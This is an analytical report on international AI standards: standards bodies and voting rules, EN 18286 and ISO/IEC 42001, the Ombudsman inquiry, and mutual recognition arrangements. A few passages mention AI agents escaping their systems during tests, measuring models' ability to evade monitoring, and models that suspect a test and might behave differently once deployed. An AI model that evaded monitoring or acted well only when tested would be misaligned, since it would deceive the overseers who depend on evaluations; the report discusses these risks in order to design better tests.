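China's rules clearly conflict with some other countries' values. *China Announces Action Plan for Global AI Governance* (American National Standards Institute, 2025) notes that the rules prioritise alignment with "core socialist values". A government that protects criticism of its leaders could not adopt that criterion, however well China measured it. The countries could leave the subject out of a common standard, or they could agree on a procedure instead of a result. Schiff suggests procedures such as human rights impact assessments, which require a developer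 to examine the effects on people but do not dictate the findings. But a developer can fill in the forms and change nothing.

Countries that want the same thing may still tolerate different amounts of risk, as with the triage tool's miss rate. One government might accept an AI agent that escapes its assigned computer systems in 1 test out of 100, while another might accept only 1 in 10,000. Both could use a common scale and set their own limits. Electrical engineers already do this with the IP code, an international system that grades how well a casing keeps out dust and water. The code defines the grades without specifying which one a garden lamp or a phone needs.

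Research can more easily settle disputes over what counts as evidence. The EU's code asks developers of the most capable models for a written justification with test results, while China relies heavily on the share of acceptable answers to a set of questions. Researchers could check which better predicts incidents after release. Schiff describes a related choice between standards that prescribe a process and those that prescribe an outcome. Assessors can more easily verify that a developer followed a process, but outcomes are closer to what the public cares about. A country could ask for both, but this would cost developers more.

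Economic interest can lead a government to oppose a criterion it considers reasonable. *Crafting an AI Compass* (Canayaz and Wang, 2024) found that standards for such things as machine learning methods and data interchange encourage corporate investment, while frameworks for societal and privacy considerations discourage it. A government that wants AI companies to invest therefore has a reason to accept the technical standards and resist the societal and privacy frameworks, even if its citizens care about privacy as much as anyone. A longer transition period, help with testing costs or access to a foreign market might change its mind even if better evidence does not.

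Finally, a government may accept a criterion but distrust whoever applies it. According to Tech Policy Press' *Can the United Nations Bring the World Together on AI*, the state-backed China Academy of Information and Communications Technology leads a push on AI evaluation in standards work linked to the United Nations. A foreign government could find the academy's methods sound and still doubt that it would fail a leading Chinese model. To address such doubts, foreign laboratories could rerun the tests, or observers could watch them. These checks work less well when a test contains secrets. CAISI, the American testing centre, can draw on classified knowledge of weapons, which the United States will not share with a Chinese laboratory to let it check the results.

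Real disputes usually mix several of these, and governments have a reason to present economic interests as values, because defending citizens' concerns sounds better than protecting companies' profits. An offer to cover the cost can sometimes show which is behind an objection. If a government drops its objection to a bias test once someone else pays for the testing, the objection was mostly about cost.

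### Agreement among experts and among governments

*Competition and cooperation in artificial intelligence standard setting* (von Ingersleben-Seip, 2023) finds that technical experts from rivals such as the United States and China readily collaborate on technical AI standards in transnational standards organisations. Governments are much less willing to collaborate on global ethical standards in international organisations. The study attributes the difference to who the members are, which issues they work on and which "games" they play, meaning situations in which each player's best choice depends on what the others do. Two engineers choosing a data format both gain if they pick the same one, even if each would rather have used their own, whereas two governments negotiating limits on face recognition may each prefer no agreement to the other's terms.

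Cooperation is weakest where values matter most. This pattern seems to support the values argument, but the members and the setting also change with the subject. Governments might be just as stubborn about a technical standard if diplomats negotiated it in public, and engineers might make progress on an ethical standard. Von Ingersleben-Seip also describes the study's empirical analysis as preliminary, so the study is better evidence that the pattern exists than that values cause it.

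A fairer test is whether technical experts can agree when the subject is ethical. ISO and IEC have published a technical report on assessing bias in AI, ISO/IEC TR 24027, which Schiff cites among standards that raise expectations about performance but often don't set precise numerical thresholds. Experts from many countries could evidently agree on ways to look for bias. It is harder for them to agree on how much bias to allow, and most of them have no mandate to decide that.

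The line between technical and ethical standards has also blurred since 2023. ITPro's *Technical standards bodies hope to deliver AI success with ethical development practices* describes the Seoul Statement, in which ISO, IEC and the International Telecommunication Union set out four principles for including ethics in their standards. If these bodies act on it, some of the arguments between governments will move into the engineers' committees. China will be well represented there, since SESEC's *SAC/SC42 Plenary Meeting* (2026), a European report on Chinese standards work, counted over 100 Chinese experts registered with the ISO/IEC committee on AI. The count doesn't show how often those experts agree with the others.

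Shared technical standards could still reduce the work of complying with several laws. Faveri and colleagues think that if European and international standards bodies adopt each other's work, parts of compliance could become consistent across the EU, the United States and China. Not every standard needs every country to take part. *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (2024) describes three models of cooperation, each with a different set of countries, including one for the United States and China. Those two might agree on a test of whether AI systems help people make biological weapons, and leave standards for fairness in hiring to groups of countries with more similar laws.

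### What shared definitions and mappings establish

Governments have already agreed on much of the vocabulary. The OECD defines an AI system, roughly, as a machine-based system that infers from its input how to produce outputs such as predictions, content, recommendations or decisions. The EU's AI Act closely follows the OECD's 2023 wording, and NIST's framework adapts an earlier OECD version. Yet the EU can fine a company for failing to assess a model's risks, while NIST's framework is voluntary. Agreeing on which systems count as AI doesn't settle what those systems have to achieve.

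Mappings, or "crosswalks", go a step further by using a table to set each requirement in one framework beside the nearest requirement in another. The programme for ISO/IEC JTC 1's *ISO/IEC AI workshop sessions* includes a presentation of crosswalks between NIST's framework and ISO/IEC 42001, the standard for how organisations manage AI. Singapore and NIST published a crosswalk between NIST's framework and AI Verify in 2023. A company that has documented its testing for one framework can use the table to see which documents might also serve for the other, and what is missing.

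However, a mapping does not show that two frameworks' requirements are equally strict, or that a regulator using one framework will accept evidence gathered under the other. Both could have an entry called "test for bias", with one requiring the company to record that it considered bias and the other requiring error rates by group. NIST's framework and AI Verify are also unusually easy to match, because both are voluntary and neither has a pass mark. They could match on every line without any agreement on how safe a system must be.

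### When nobody knows how to measure

Even if all countries had the same values, they could still disagree, because the science of measuring AI is immature. Experts do not agree on how to measure some of the most important properties, as a dispute in late 2026 between OpenAI and Anthropic illustrates.

On 22 November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), proposed in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that perplexity be used to compare developers and inform shared safety standards. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and a lower value means better prediction. At each step, the model assigns a probability to every possible next word or piece of a word. If *p* is the probability it gave to the one that came next, the loss is the average of −ln *p* over the whole text, and perplexity is *e* raised to the power of the loss. A perplexity of 8 means that the model was, on average,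 as uncertain as if it had to choose among eight equally likely words.

OpenAI's leaders then turned the idea into a policy proposal. According to *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026), Sam Altman and Greg Brockman want AI developers to agree on limits to how capable AI may become relative to people. A developer could pass each limit only after showing that it had adequate safeguards. Altman and Brockman favour perplexity as the measure, and think the first limit should depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. They do not say where that limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a developer that broke the rules.

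Anthropic's chief science officer replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). Kaplan welcomed the idea of shared measures and published Anthropic's own figures, but objected to basing a limit on loss, which covers only the first of two training stages. In that stage, a model learns to predict text. It then learns from rewards to solve problems, write code and behave well, in a stage called reinforcement learning.

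凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a report from the Chinese news site ifeng, reproduces some of Kaplan's figures. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same loss but score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's internal index of capability. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3 but scores lower, 137 against 149. A limit on loss would therefore have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3. Kaplan adds that a developer could change its training to make the loss look worse without weakening the model. A limit might also lead developers to use more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan considers more likely to produce models that act against human intentions.

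Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* gives an independent estimate of how much progress a cap on perplexity would miss. Among reasoning models whose weights anyone can download, capability at a fixed perplexity rose about half as fast as it did at the frontier of these models (95 per cent confidence interval 35 to 75 per cent). If the same held for the leading companies' models, a cap could at most halve the speed of progress. Ivanov is unsure that it would hold, especially since companies under a cap would put more effort into everything the cap left out.

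OpenAI and Anthropic both have their headquarters in San Francisco, so a clash between national philosophies cannot explain their dispute. Both companies' leaders say they want safeguards to keep up with capability. Commercial interest may play some part, because a limit most constrains the company closest to it. But the mismatch between GPT-4.5 and o3 would be a problem for any regulator, whether in Brussels, Beijing or Washington. Kaplan proposes tracking three things besides loss: a finished model's overall capability, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much it speeds up AI research. These are closer to what people worry about, but harder to measure.

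Tests of behaviour have a different problem because the model may notice them. Some models have stated during a test that they might be being tested. A test of whether a model behaves as people intend is useful only if the model would behave the same way in ordinary use. A model that behaves well because it suspects a test could pass in every country and then act differently once deployed.

A model that says it suspects a test has not necessarily behaved better because of that suspicion. To find out, researchers would need to know how often the model suspects a test during real work and whether the suspicion changes its behaviour. Until they can answer such questions, two governments could agree that a model must never deceive its operators and adopt the same test, but learn little from the result.

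Poor measurement also makes disagreements seem to be more about values than they are. When several methods are defensible, each government can choose the one that suits its industry or politics, and the choice then looks like a matter of principle. Better methods would resolve some of these disputes but could sharpen others. In the triage example, the two countries have complete data and disagree only about what fairness means.

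### Which levels of agreement are at risk

Of the six levels of agreement, the values argument applies mainly to criteria and their thresholds, and to some criteria more than others. Countries are unlikely to share a criterion for acceptable political speech and may struggle to share one for fairness, but they have good reasons to share one for help with biological weapons. Even when they agree on a criterion, differences in risk tolerance can keep them from agreeing on a threshold.

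Differences in values are unlikely to prevent countries from agreeing on vocabulary, as the OECD's definition shows, or on principles, as long as they stay broad. Immature science is a bigger threat to common test methods than differences in values are. The shortage of competent assessors also has little to do with values. A country may refuse another's results because the two use different criteria or because it distrusts the assessor, and agreement on values would not remove that distrust.

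## How standards bodies reach agreement and why it takes long

When countries do share criteria for AI, a committee has usually written them. The EU's AI Act requires "an appropriate level of accuracy", but somebody has to specify how developers measure accuracy and what they must record. Governments leave much of this work to standards bodies, which are slow. The first European standard for the AI Act took nearly three and a half years from the Commission's request to official recognition.

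### Who writes the standards, who votes and who pays

The main international committee on AI standards is SC 42, which ISO and IEC set up in 2017. Each participating country has one vote, so Luxembourg's vote counts as much as China's. The European committee is JTC 21, which CEN and CENELEC set up in 2021. CEN and CENELEC are private associations of national standards bodies from 34 countries: the 27 EU members and seven others, including the United Kingdom and Türkiye. Their formal votes give larger countries more weight.

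In both committees, experts write the text in working groups and national bodies vote on it. A company has no vote of its own, but its employees can draft clauses, and a multinational can have employees in several national delegations. Other bodies work differently:

| Body | Who approves a document | Who pays for the work |
|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC SC 42 | National standards bodies, with one vote per participating country | National bodies and the experts' employers |
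| CEN-CENELEC JTC 21 | National standards bodies, with weighted formal votes | National bodies and employers, with some EU grants |
| IEEE, an association of engineers | Individuals or companies that join the ballot; 75 per cent must approve | Participants and their employers |
| ITU, the United Nations telecommunications agency | Member governments, with companies taking part as paying members | Governments and companies |
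| NIST, the US standards agency | The agency itself, usually after public comment | US taxpayers |
| China's national committees | Members from companies, state institutes and agencies, then the government | Members' employers and the state |

Unlike the other standards bodies, NIST writes its own guidance without an international vote. A private organisation, the American National Standards Institute, represents the United States at ISO, and NIST staff can join its delegations. China has a national AI committee that mirrors SC 42, but a separate cybersecurity committee wrote the test requirements for Chinese chatbots.

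Employers usually pay the experts' salaries and travel costs. This is easy for a large company, which may recover the money if the standard suits its products, but harder for a charity or a university. The EU covers some of the gap. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ* on AI standards, one programme has given over €7 million to more than 900 European experts in digital standards. That is roughly €8,000 each, which covers some trips but not three years of an engineer's work on a standard.

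### Why consensus favours processes over numbers

ISO and IEC define consensus as general agreement without "sustained opposition to substantial issues" from any important part of the interests concerned. Consensus does not require unanimity. The committee's leaders judge whether an objection is serious enough to count, and they must try to resolve it before moving on.

A draft international standard must also pass a vote. At least two-thirds of the participating countries that vote must be in favour, and no more than a quarter of all votes can be against, not counting abstentions. If 30 participating countries vote, 22 in favour and 8 against, the draft fails despite having 73 per cent support, because 8 is more than a quarter of 30.

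Such rules make it hard to adopt a numerical threshold. Suppose the 30 countries are writing a standard for triage tools and must decide what share of urgent patients a tool may miss. Ten countries want a limit of 2 per cent, ten want 3 and ten want 5. If each group votes against the other figures, every figure loses by 20 votes to 10. But all 30 countries could support a clause that requires the manufacturer to set a limit, justify it and document the results. Real delegations compromise more than this, but a numerical limit still attracts opposition more easily than a process requirement does, because a company whose product would fail the limit knows exactly what it stands to lose.

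AI standards lack numbers for other reasons besides consensus. Many cover every sector, and no single error rate would make sense for both hiring and emergency medicine. The science of measuring AI is also immature. Where measurement is settled, standards bodies agree on numbers without much trouble, as ISO did with the dimensions of shipping containers.

The first AI Act standard, EN 18286, mostly sets process requirements for how a company should organise itself to comply with the Act, and leaves most of the technical detail to other standards. Its October 2025 draft, which iTeh Standards' *Artificial intelligence* (2026) reproduces in part, has clauses on quality policy, staff competence, data management, testing, suppliers and serious-incident reporting. The draft defines quality as compliance with all the duties that the Act places on providers.

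### What an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate shows

ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, is the best-known result of this approach. An organisation that follows it has to adopt an AI policy, assign responsibilities, assess risks, consider how its systems affect people and society, audit itself and correct what goes wrong. An annex lists 38 controls, and the organisation must give reasons for leaving any out. An outside auditor reads the records and interviews staff. A certificate normally lasts three years, with yearly checks.

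An auditor of the triage firm would want to know whether the firm had set a limit on missed patients, who had approved it, and what the firm did when a test exceeded it. The standard contains no limit. If the firm sets a limit of 5 per cent and its tool misses 4 per cent, the firm has followed its own procedure. If a competitor sets a limit of 2 per cent, finds that its tool misses 3 per cent, and does nothing, it would do worse in the audit even though its tool is better.

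The certificate's stated scope may also be limited to one division or product line. It provides little evidence about the underlying frontier model, which its developer may update between audits. Still, a firm where nobody is responsible for complaints or incidents should struggle to pass the audit, so the certificate is some evidence that the firm would notice if its tool began to fail. A hospital that wants to know how often the tool fails also needs test results.

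The EU considered using ISO/IEC 42001 for the AI Act's quality management rules but decided against it. In its reply to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, the European Commission said that the standard and the Act differ fundamentally in their aims and in what they mean by "risk". ISO's management standards define risk as the effect of uncertainty, usually on an organisation's objectives, while the Act defines it by the probability and severity of harm. Suppose a bank's credit software wrongly rejects applicants from a small ethnic group. The bank loses few customers, so the risk to its business is small, but the harm to each applicant may be serious. ISO/IEC 42001 requires the bank to consider such effects but gives it considerable freedom in how to address them.

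### One standard from request to recognition

The Commission therefore asked for a new standard, which became EN 18286. The table traces its progress.

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 22 May 2023 | The Commission requests AI standards from CEN and CENELEC |
| February 2025 | The Commission reviews all the drafts and finds problems |
| 2025 | The Commission amends its request to match the final AI Act |
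| 30 October 2025 | The draft of EN 18286 goes out for public enquiry |
| 11 June 2026 | The formal vote of national bodies closes |
| 12 July 2026 | CEN and CENELEC adopt the standard |
| 14 October 2026 | The standard gains legal effect through official citation |

The last two dates come from Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*, part of a database that tracks digital regulation. In the public enquiry, anyone could comment on the draft through a national standards body. The national bodies then approved the final text, and the Commission checked it against the Act before citing it in the EU's *Official Journal*.

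Drafting took much longer than voting. About 29 months passed between the request and the public enquiry, and less than a year between the enquiry and official citation. In October 2025 the boards of CEN and CENELEC tried to speed things up by allowing committees to publish a standard after a positive enquiry without a second vote, according to Longterm Wiki, an online reference site. EN 18286 had a formal vote anyway. Skipping it could have saved some months, but would not have shortened the drafting.

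Adoption by CEN and CENELEC also has effects outside the EU. Members must make each European standard a national standard without changing it. *Standard Setting* (2024), artificialintelligenceact.eu's guide to the process, explains that they must also remove national standards that conflict with it. The United Kingdom has no AI Act, but its standards body is a member. That body would normally have to publish a British version of a standard written for the EU's law, although British companies would not have to follow it at home.

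### How a voluntary standard acquires legal force

EN 18286 is voluntary in the EU, but since October 2026, a provider that follows it has had a "presumption of conformity", which means authorities must presume that it meets the parts of the AI Act that the standard covers. According to the Commission's FAQ, this shifts the burden of proof to the authorities, who have to show that the provider does not comply. A provider that uses its own method must prove compliance itself. For biometric systems, full use of harmonised standards also removes the need for an outside assessment.

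Small companies may depend on harmonised standards the most, because they can least afford to work out their own interpretation of the law. *European AI Standards* (Kilian, Jäck and Ebel, 2025) draws on interviews with 23 European organisations that develop AI, including the model developer Mistral and the defence company Helsing, and calls these standards "the cornerstone of efficient EU AI Act compliance".

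In *James Elliott* (2016), the EU Court of Justice held that a harmonised standard forms part of EU law. In *Public.Resource.Org* (2024), it found an overriding public interest in giving people access to harmonised standards, because citizens should be able to read the law that applies to them. The Commission interprets the second ruling narrowly. In its view, a standard has legal effects only once it has been officially cited, so the public has no similar right to drafts, minutes or experts' contributions.

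The World Trade Organization's Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade requires a government that regulates products to use relevant international standards as a basis for its rules. The government may depart from them if they would be ineffective or inappropriate for a legitimate aim, such as protecting health. If it follows them in pursuing such an aim, the WTO presumes that its rules are not an unnecessary obstacle to trade, though another country can try to prove otherwise.

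Peru won a case against the EU on these grounds in 2002. The EU had allowed only one species of fish to be called "sardines" on a tin. An international food standard let sellers use the name for other species, including one that Peru exports, if they added a qualifier such as the country of origin.

A country could similarly complain that the EU should have based its rules on ISO/IEC 42001. The EU would answer that the standard is inappropriate because it defines risk in a way that does not match the Act's aim of protecting people. It is hard to predict who would win. The agreement covers goods, so AI sold as an online service might fall outside it. The WTO's appeals body stopped working in 2019 after the United States blocked new appointments, so a losing government can appeal and leave the case undecided. The threat of a complaint is therefore weaker than the text of the agreement suggests,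 but it still gives governments a reason to want their preferred approach in an international standard.

The legal force that makes a standard useful also makes it slower to write, because it raises the stakes for people whose consent, or at least silence, the committee needs. They will oppose a clause for months that they would let pass in voluntary guidance. Suppose two companies test for bias in different ways. If the standard adopts the first company's method, that company can carry on as before, while the second has to rebuild its tests or defend them to a regulator. Consumer groups have as much reason to fight, since a vague clause could shield a harmful product from the authorities.

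### The European standards in late 2026

The Commission requested standards in ten areas: risk management, data quality, record keeping, transparency, human oversight, accuracy, robustness, cybersecurity, quality management and conformity assessment. Smith, who writes a newsletter on AI standards, reports that the standards were due by August 2025 but slipped to 2026.

EN 18286, which covers quality management, was the first standard in its set to appear. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced its publication on 30 July and described it as one of the first parts of a larger set. Other parts were still drafts that summer. iTeh Standards' *prEN 18229-1* (2026), on record keeping, and *prEN 18282* (2026), on cybersecurity, both reproduce drafts with Slovenian covers dated July 2026. EN 18286 took almost a year to get from public enquiry to official citation. At that pace,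 a draft that entered enquiry in mid-2026 would gain legal effect in mid-2027, about six months before the first high-risk duties are now due to start.

A provider can already use EN 18286 to show that its company is properly organised. A hospital would most like to know whether the provider's system is accurate and secure enough, but without the technical standards, the provider gets no presumption that it is.

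The problems the Commission found in its February 2025 review explain part of the delay. They concerned how detailed the technical requirements were, how the standards fitted together, and what each should cover. Under the Commission's checklist, requirements must leave no room for arbitrary choices and tests must be reproducible. This makes consensus harder, since delegates often settle a disagreement by choosing words that each can interpret differently. A draft that the committee accepts can therefore fail the Commission's review, and revising it to pass can lose votes.

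The subject was also new. Corporate Europe Observatory, which monitors corporate lobbying, told the Commission that harmonised standards had never before explicitly addressed fundamental rights. Engineers have long tested whether lift cables will break, but they have much less experience testing whether software violates someone's dignity. The committee also began work before the Act was final, and the Commission had to amend its request in 2025.

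In its February 2026 reply to the Ombudsman, the Commission said it was concerned about the delay and had urged CEN and CENELEC to act. The Act allows the Commission to write its own "common specifications", which would also give a presumption of conformity. It had no plans to do so, but would reconsider if the finished standards proved inadequate. Meanwhile, it might issue guidance, which is faster to write but does not shift the burden of proof.

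### Whether large companies dominate

Corporate Europe Observatory complained to the Ombudsman in July 2025 that a few large companies dominated the drafting. It wanted the Commission to publish the experts' affiliations, make consultants name their clients, open the minutes and working documents to the public, and ensure a better balance of interests.

The Commission replied that the work needs people who understand how companies build AI, and that companies will be the main users of the standards. It cited a March 2025 questionnaire in which civil society, public authorities, academics and independents made up more than half of JTC 21's experts. Small Business Standards, which represents small firms, leads the working group that drafted EN 18286. ANEC, a consumer organisation, has experts in every working group and has contributed to EN 18286 from the beginning, according to CEN-CENELEC's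 *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026). The EU gives an average of €1.37 million a year to ANEC and €366,000 to the European Trade Union Confederation for their work on standards of all kinds.

These facts count against the strongest version of the charge, but they don't settle it. "Independents" could include consultants whose clients are large technology companies. A headcount is also a poor measure of influence, because an engineer who works on a standard full-time will probably shape more of it than a professor who joins one call a month. Outsiders can't check who employs each expert, because the committee's online platform shows only which national body appointed them, and the code of conduct restricts what participants may reveal about one another. The Commission says it holds no official statistics on the membership.

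JTC 21 has good reason to include companies for their expertise, but that is a weak argument for keeping their names secret. The Commission rejected applying the rules for its own expert groups, because those rules exclude people with conflicts of interest and would shut out AI developers. But JTC 21 could publish affiliations without excluding anyone. The Commission also worries that disclosure might damage CEN and CENELEC's business, since they sell their standards. This concern applies more to draft texts than to a list of names.

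The inquiry changed how the Commission describes its role. In January 2025 the European Commission (2025) told Corporate Europe Observatory that it was not responsible for the content of the standards or for how CEN and CENELEC produced them. By February 2026 the Commission acknowledged a "central role" before, during and after the drafting. Seven of its officials observe JTC 21 but do not draft or vote.

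The European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, decided the case on 25 November 2026. The European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026) reports that she found no maladministration and concluded that the Commission had taken concrete steps to keep the standards bodies accountable and that it reviews the substance of standards before approving them. But she stressed that transparency matters for measures so important to EU law, and made several suggestions. Two days later, the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) made her request for more transparency public. The Commission does not have to follow it, and CEN and CENELEC are private bodies that set their own procedures, so any change depends largely on how hard the Commission presses them.

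### Rival standards and absent countries

Several bodies can write standards on the same subject. For example, IEEE has a standard on algorithmic bias, and ISO and IEC have a joint technical report on it. Some duplication is useful, because a second body can make progress while the first is stuck. But companies may choose the least demanding standard, and buyers may not know how the standards differ.

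Europe has tried to limit the duplication. Under an agreement with ISO, CEN can adopt international standards in full, and the Commission says it prefers them when they fit the law. When they don't, as with ISO/IEC 42001, companies face two standards on similar subjects. The draft of EN 18286 includes an annex matching its clauses to those of ISO/IEC 42001 and lets a company build on its existing management system. The triage firm could so keep one set of records for both, but a certificate for ISO/IEC 42001 would not give it the EU's presumption of conformity.

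Poorer countries have little say in these standards. ISO is open to every country's standards body, but many of the smallest economies have cheaper memberships with limited voting rights. Even a full member needs AI specialists who can spend years on drafts, usually in English. According to the European Commission, even European consumer and environmental groups with EU funding struggle with the length and cost of the process, and a standards body with one person for all of information technology will find it much harder.

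Developing countries that take little part in writing international standards may still end up using them, because writing their own would be expensive and the WTO's rules encourage them to start from the international ones. Under the WTO's principles for international standards, standards bodies should help developing countries take part, but the principles provide no funding for anybody's time. A health ministry that adopts ISO/IEC 42001 gets a tested way to check how a supplier manages its AI. But the standard doesn't require the supplier to test a triage tool in every language patients speak, so a ministry whose patients speak ten languages would have to add that requirement itself.

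## Accepting another country's assessments without identical rules

A health ministry that needs extra tests in its patients' languages can run those itself and accept the parts of a foreign assessment that it trusts. Governments have tried this for decades with radios, firewalls and medical devices, and some of their agreements work much better than others.

### Four arrangements and what each demands

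Suppose a laboratory in Country A has assessed the triage tool, and Country B has to decide how much of that work to accept.

| Arrangement | What Country B accepts | What Country B has to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Identical rules | Any tool that passed in Country A, since both countries apply the same text | Country A's assessors and its enforcement |
| Equivalent rules | Tools that meet Country A's different rules, on the view that these protect patients equally well | Country A's whole system, including later changes to it |
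| Recognised results | Tests that Country A's laboratories carry out against Country B's rules | The laboratories, and whoever supervises them |
| Recognised accreditation | The judgement of Country A's accreditation body that a laboratory is competent | That accreditation body |

The EU has identical rules for most products within its own market. It uses equivalence for personal data. Companies may send this data freely to countries whose data protection the European Commission considers adequate, such as Japan.

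Equivalence commits a government to more than recognising test results or accreditation does. Suppose Country A lets a tool miss 5 per cent of urgent patients and Country B allows only 2 per cent. To accept Country A's rules as equivalent, Country B would have to believe that something else in them, perhaps a requirement that a nurse recheck every patient, makes up for the difference. If Country B only recognises Country A's test results, a laboratory in Country A tests the tool against Country B's 2 per cent limit. Recognising accreditation commits Country B to even less, because it only establishes which laboratories' results are worth considering.

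### What recognition saves

As an illustration, say a full assessment of the triage tool costs 30,000 euros, and a recognition check, in which a regulator confirms that a foreign report is genuine and covers the right requirements, costs 3,000. Without recognition, a firm that sells in five countries pays for five full assessments, or 150,000 euros. With recognition, it pays for one assessment and four checks, or 42,000 euros.

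Governments can also save work by negotiating together. Five countries need ten bilateral agreements to cover every pair, and twenty need 190, but either group could instead sign one joint agreement. However, every member has to trust every other member's assessors, so one distrusted member can keep others out or make them insist on narrower terms.

Recognition also removes some useful repetition. Suppose each assessor has a 10 per cent chance of missing a certain flaw. Five assessors working separately, with unrelated mistakes, would all miss it once in 100,000 cases, whereas a single assessor working for all five countries would let it into every market one time in ten. The real difference is smaller, because assessors who use similar tests make similar mistakes, and a country that finds a flaw has to warn the others before they benefit.

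### Radios and electrical equipment between the EU and the United States

The European Community and the United States' *Agreement on Mutual Recognition* (1998) required each side to accept results from the other's assessors in six sectors: telecommunications equipment, electromagnetic compatibility (whether devices interfere with one another), electrical safety, recreational boats, medical devices and the manufacture of medicines. The assessors had to apply the importing side's requirements. Neither side had to accept the other's standards, and regulators could still set their own level of protection and ban or recall dangerous products.

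The telecommunications and electromagnetic compatibility parts still work. According to NIST's *U.S.-EU MRA and the U.S.–EEA EFTA States Mutual Recognition Agreements*, a qualified American assessor can become a notified body under the EU's radio equipment rules, and a European one can certify equipment for the American communications regulator. An American applicant needs accreditation and a nomination from NIST, and the European Commission then decides whether to approve it. NIST keeps monitoring the assessors that the Commission approves.

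The electrical safety part broke down over who would inspect the laboratories. The EU expected the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the US workplace safety agency, to rely on European authorities' inspections of European laboratories. In its *Council Decision of 21 January 2003 suspending the Community obligations* (2003), the Council of the European Union complained that the United States had not followed the agreed procedures for recognising these laboratories and that European products had lost market access as a result, and it suspended the EU's own obligations in that sector.

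OSHA was willing to accept foreign laboratories, and several of those it recognises have headquarters or facilities abroad. But its own staff audit each one every year. The two sides' agreement to recognise test results failed because OSHA would not let anyone else vouch for the laboratories.

The EU then asked OSHA to go further and accept manufacturers' own declarations that their electrical products were safe, as the EU does. OSHA refused in *Nationally Recognized Testing Laboratories; Supplier's Declaration of Conformity* (2010). American law requires OSHA's safety rules to give workers "a high degree of protection", and OSHA found no valid statistics showing that self-declaration would do so. The record did include a report by market inspectors from eight countries around the Baltic Sea, who had found more or less serious failures in about two-thirds of the products they examined. In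 5 to 10 per cent, they could not rule out a serious danger to consumers. But the inspectors gave no source data or method, and OSHA treated the figures as anecdotal.

Cost was another reason. OSHA estimated that it would need about $360 million a year to police self-declared products after sale, compared with about $1 million to run its laboratory programme. The comparison makes the existing system look cheaper than it is, because the $1 million leaves out what manufacturers pay the laboratories. But it still shows that accepting manufacturers' own declarations moves much of the cost of assurance from companies to the government.

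OSHA also lacked the legal powers that such a system needs, because it regulates employers and cannot order a manufacturer to recall an unsafe product. Such a regulator needs proof before a product reaches the workplace, even if it respects its European counterparts. The same problem could arise with AI. Most providers of high-risk systems in the EU will assess their own systems, so a foreign regulator that accepted those assessments would be relying on the companies' own claims, and it might have no power to act if they were wrong.

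In the same notice, OSHA complained that the EU did not let certifiers based abroad approve products for its market. The complaint is too broad, because American bodies can approve radio equipment under the 1998 agreement, but it is largely right about sectors without a working agreement. Under the AI Act, too, an assessor outside the EU can act as a notified body only if its country has an agreement with the EU, and the 1998 agreement does not cover AI. Electrical equipment has also remained a problem. Orgalim (2023), which represents European technology industries, was still asking for a new agreement that would let European assessors of machinery qualify for OSHA's programme, which covers 37 product categories.

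### Security certificates under the Common Criteria

The Common Criteria are international criteria for evaluating the security of products such as firewalls and smart cards. Under the Common Criteria Recognition Arrangement, 36 countries accept certificates that other members issue. Common Criteria's *Members of the CCRA* lists 18 that issue certificates, including the United States, Germany, India and Japan, and 18 that only accept them, including the United Kingdom. Accept-only membership suits countries that cannot evaluate products themselves. Cyprus joined on those terms in July 2025, as its Digital Security Authority announced.

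Hostile governments can belong to the same arrangement, as India and Pakistan do, though neither China nor Russia is a member. India issues certificates and Pakistan accepts them, but the membership list doesn't show how often Pakistani agencies rely on Indian certificates.

The arrangement has lasted partly because its members limited what they have to accept. Evaluations have seven levels of depth, from basic testing to mathematical proofs about the product's design. According to Common Criteria's *Certified Products*, members recognise certificates up to level 2. They recognise certificates up to level 4 if the product follows a collaborative protection profile, a set of requirements that an international group of experts has written for that type of product. Without such a profile, members treat a level 5 certificate as level 2.

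According to BSI's *Recognition of CC (Common Criteria) certificates in the context of the CCRA*, an earlier arrangement from May 2000 went further, covering all products up to level 4, until the current one replaced it in 2014. Members now rely on one another for deeper evaluations only where they have agreed in detail on what the evaluator must check. Shared criteria therefore let countries recognise more of each other's results, though they can recognise some without them.

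A recent change in EU law threatened the Common Criteria arrangement, which requires a government body to issue certificates or supervise the work. The EU replaced its members' national certification schemes with a single European one, in which private companies issue the certificates. CSEC's *302 CCRA-certificate approval* (2025) describes the solution in Sweden, where CSEC is the government's certification body for IT security. CSEC licenses the private certifiers and reviews each certificate for which they want international recognition. A certificate that fails this review remains valid in the EU but does not carry the international mark. This solution is still new, because national bodies in the EU lost the right to issue new certificates at the end of February 2026.

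### One audit for several medical regulators

The Medical Device Single Audit Program has five full members: Australia, Brazil, Canada, Japan and the United States. A manufacturer hires one auditing organisation recognised by the programme, and all five regulators can use its report. The countries' rules don't have to match. *Medical Device Single Audit Program (MDSAP)*, by DNV, one of these organisations, explains that the auditor checks the company against both ISO 13485, the international standard for quality management in medical devices, and each country's own requirements.

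The audit covers how a company designs and makes its devices. If the triage firm sold its tool in all five countries, one auditor could check how the firm handles complaints, software changes and supplier problems. Each regulator would still decide whether the tool could go on sale.

The programme has lasted because regulators give up very little by taking part. The members ran a pilot from 2014 to 2016 and compared the results with criteria they had set beforehand. According to the FDA's *Medical Device Single Audit Program (MDSAP)*, the US agency may accept audit reports in place of its routine inspections, but it still carries out its own inspections under the law on radiation from electronic products.

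Levy, Pilgrim and Loh (2026) report in *MDSAP Updates and Possible Requirement in Brazil* that 7,357 facilities took part as of June 2025, 4.2 per cent more than a year earlier. Only Canada requires the audit, and it exempts the lowest-risk devices. That requirement probably explains much of the participation, since a company that needs the audit for Canada can use it in four other countries at little extra cost.

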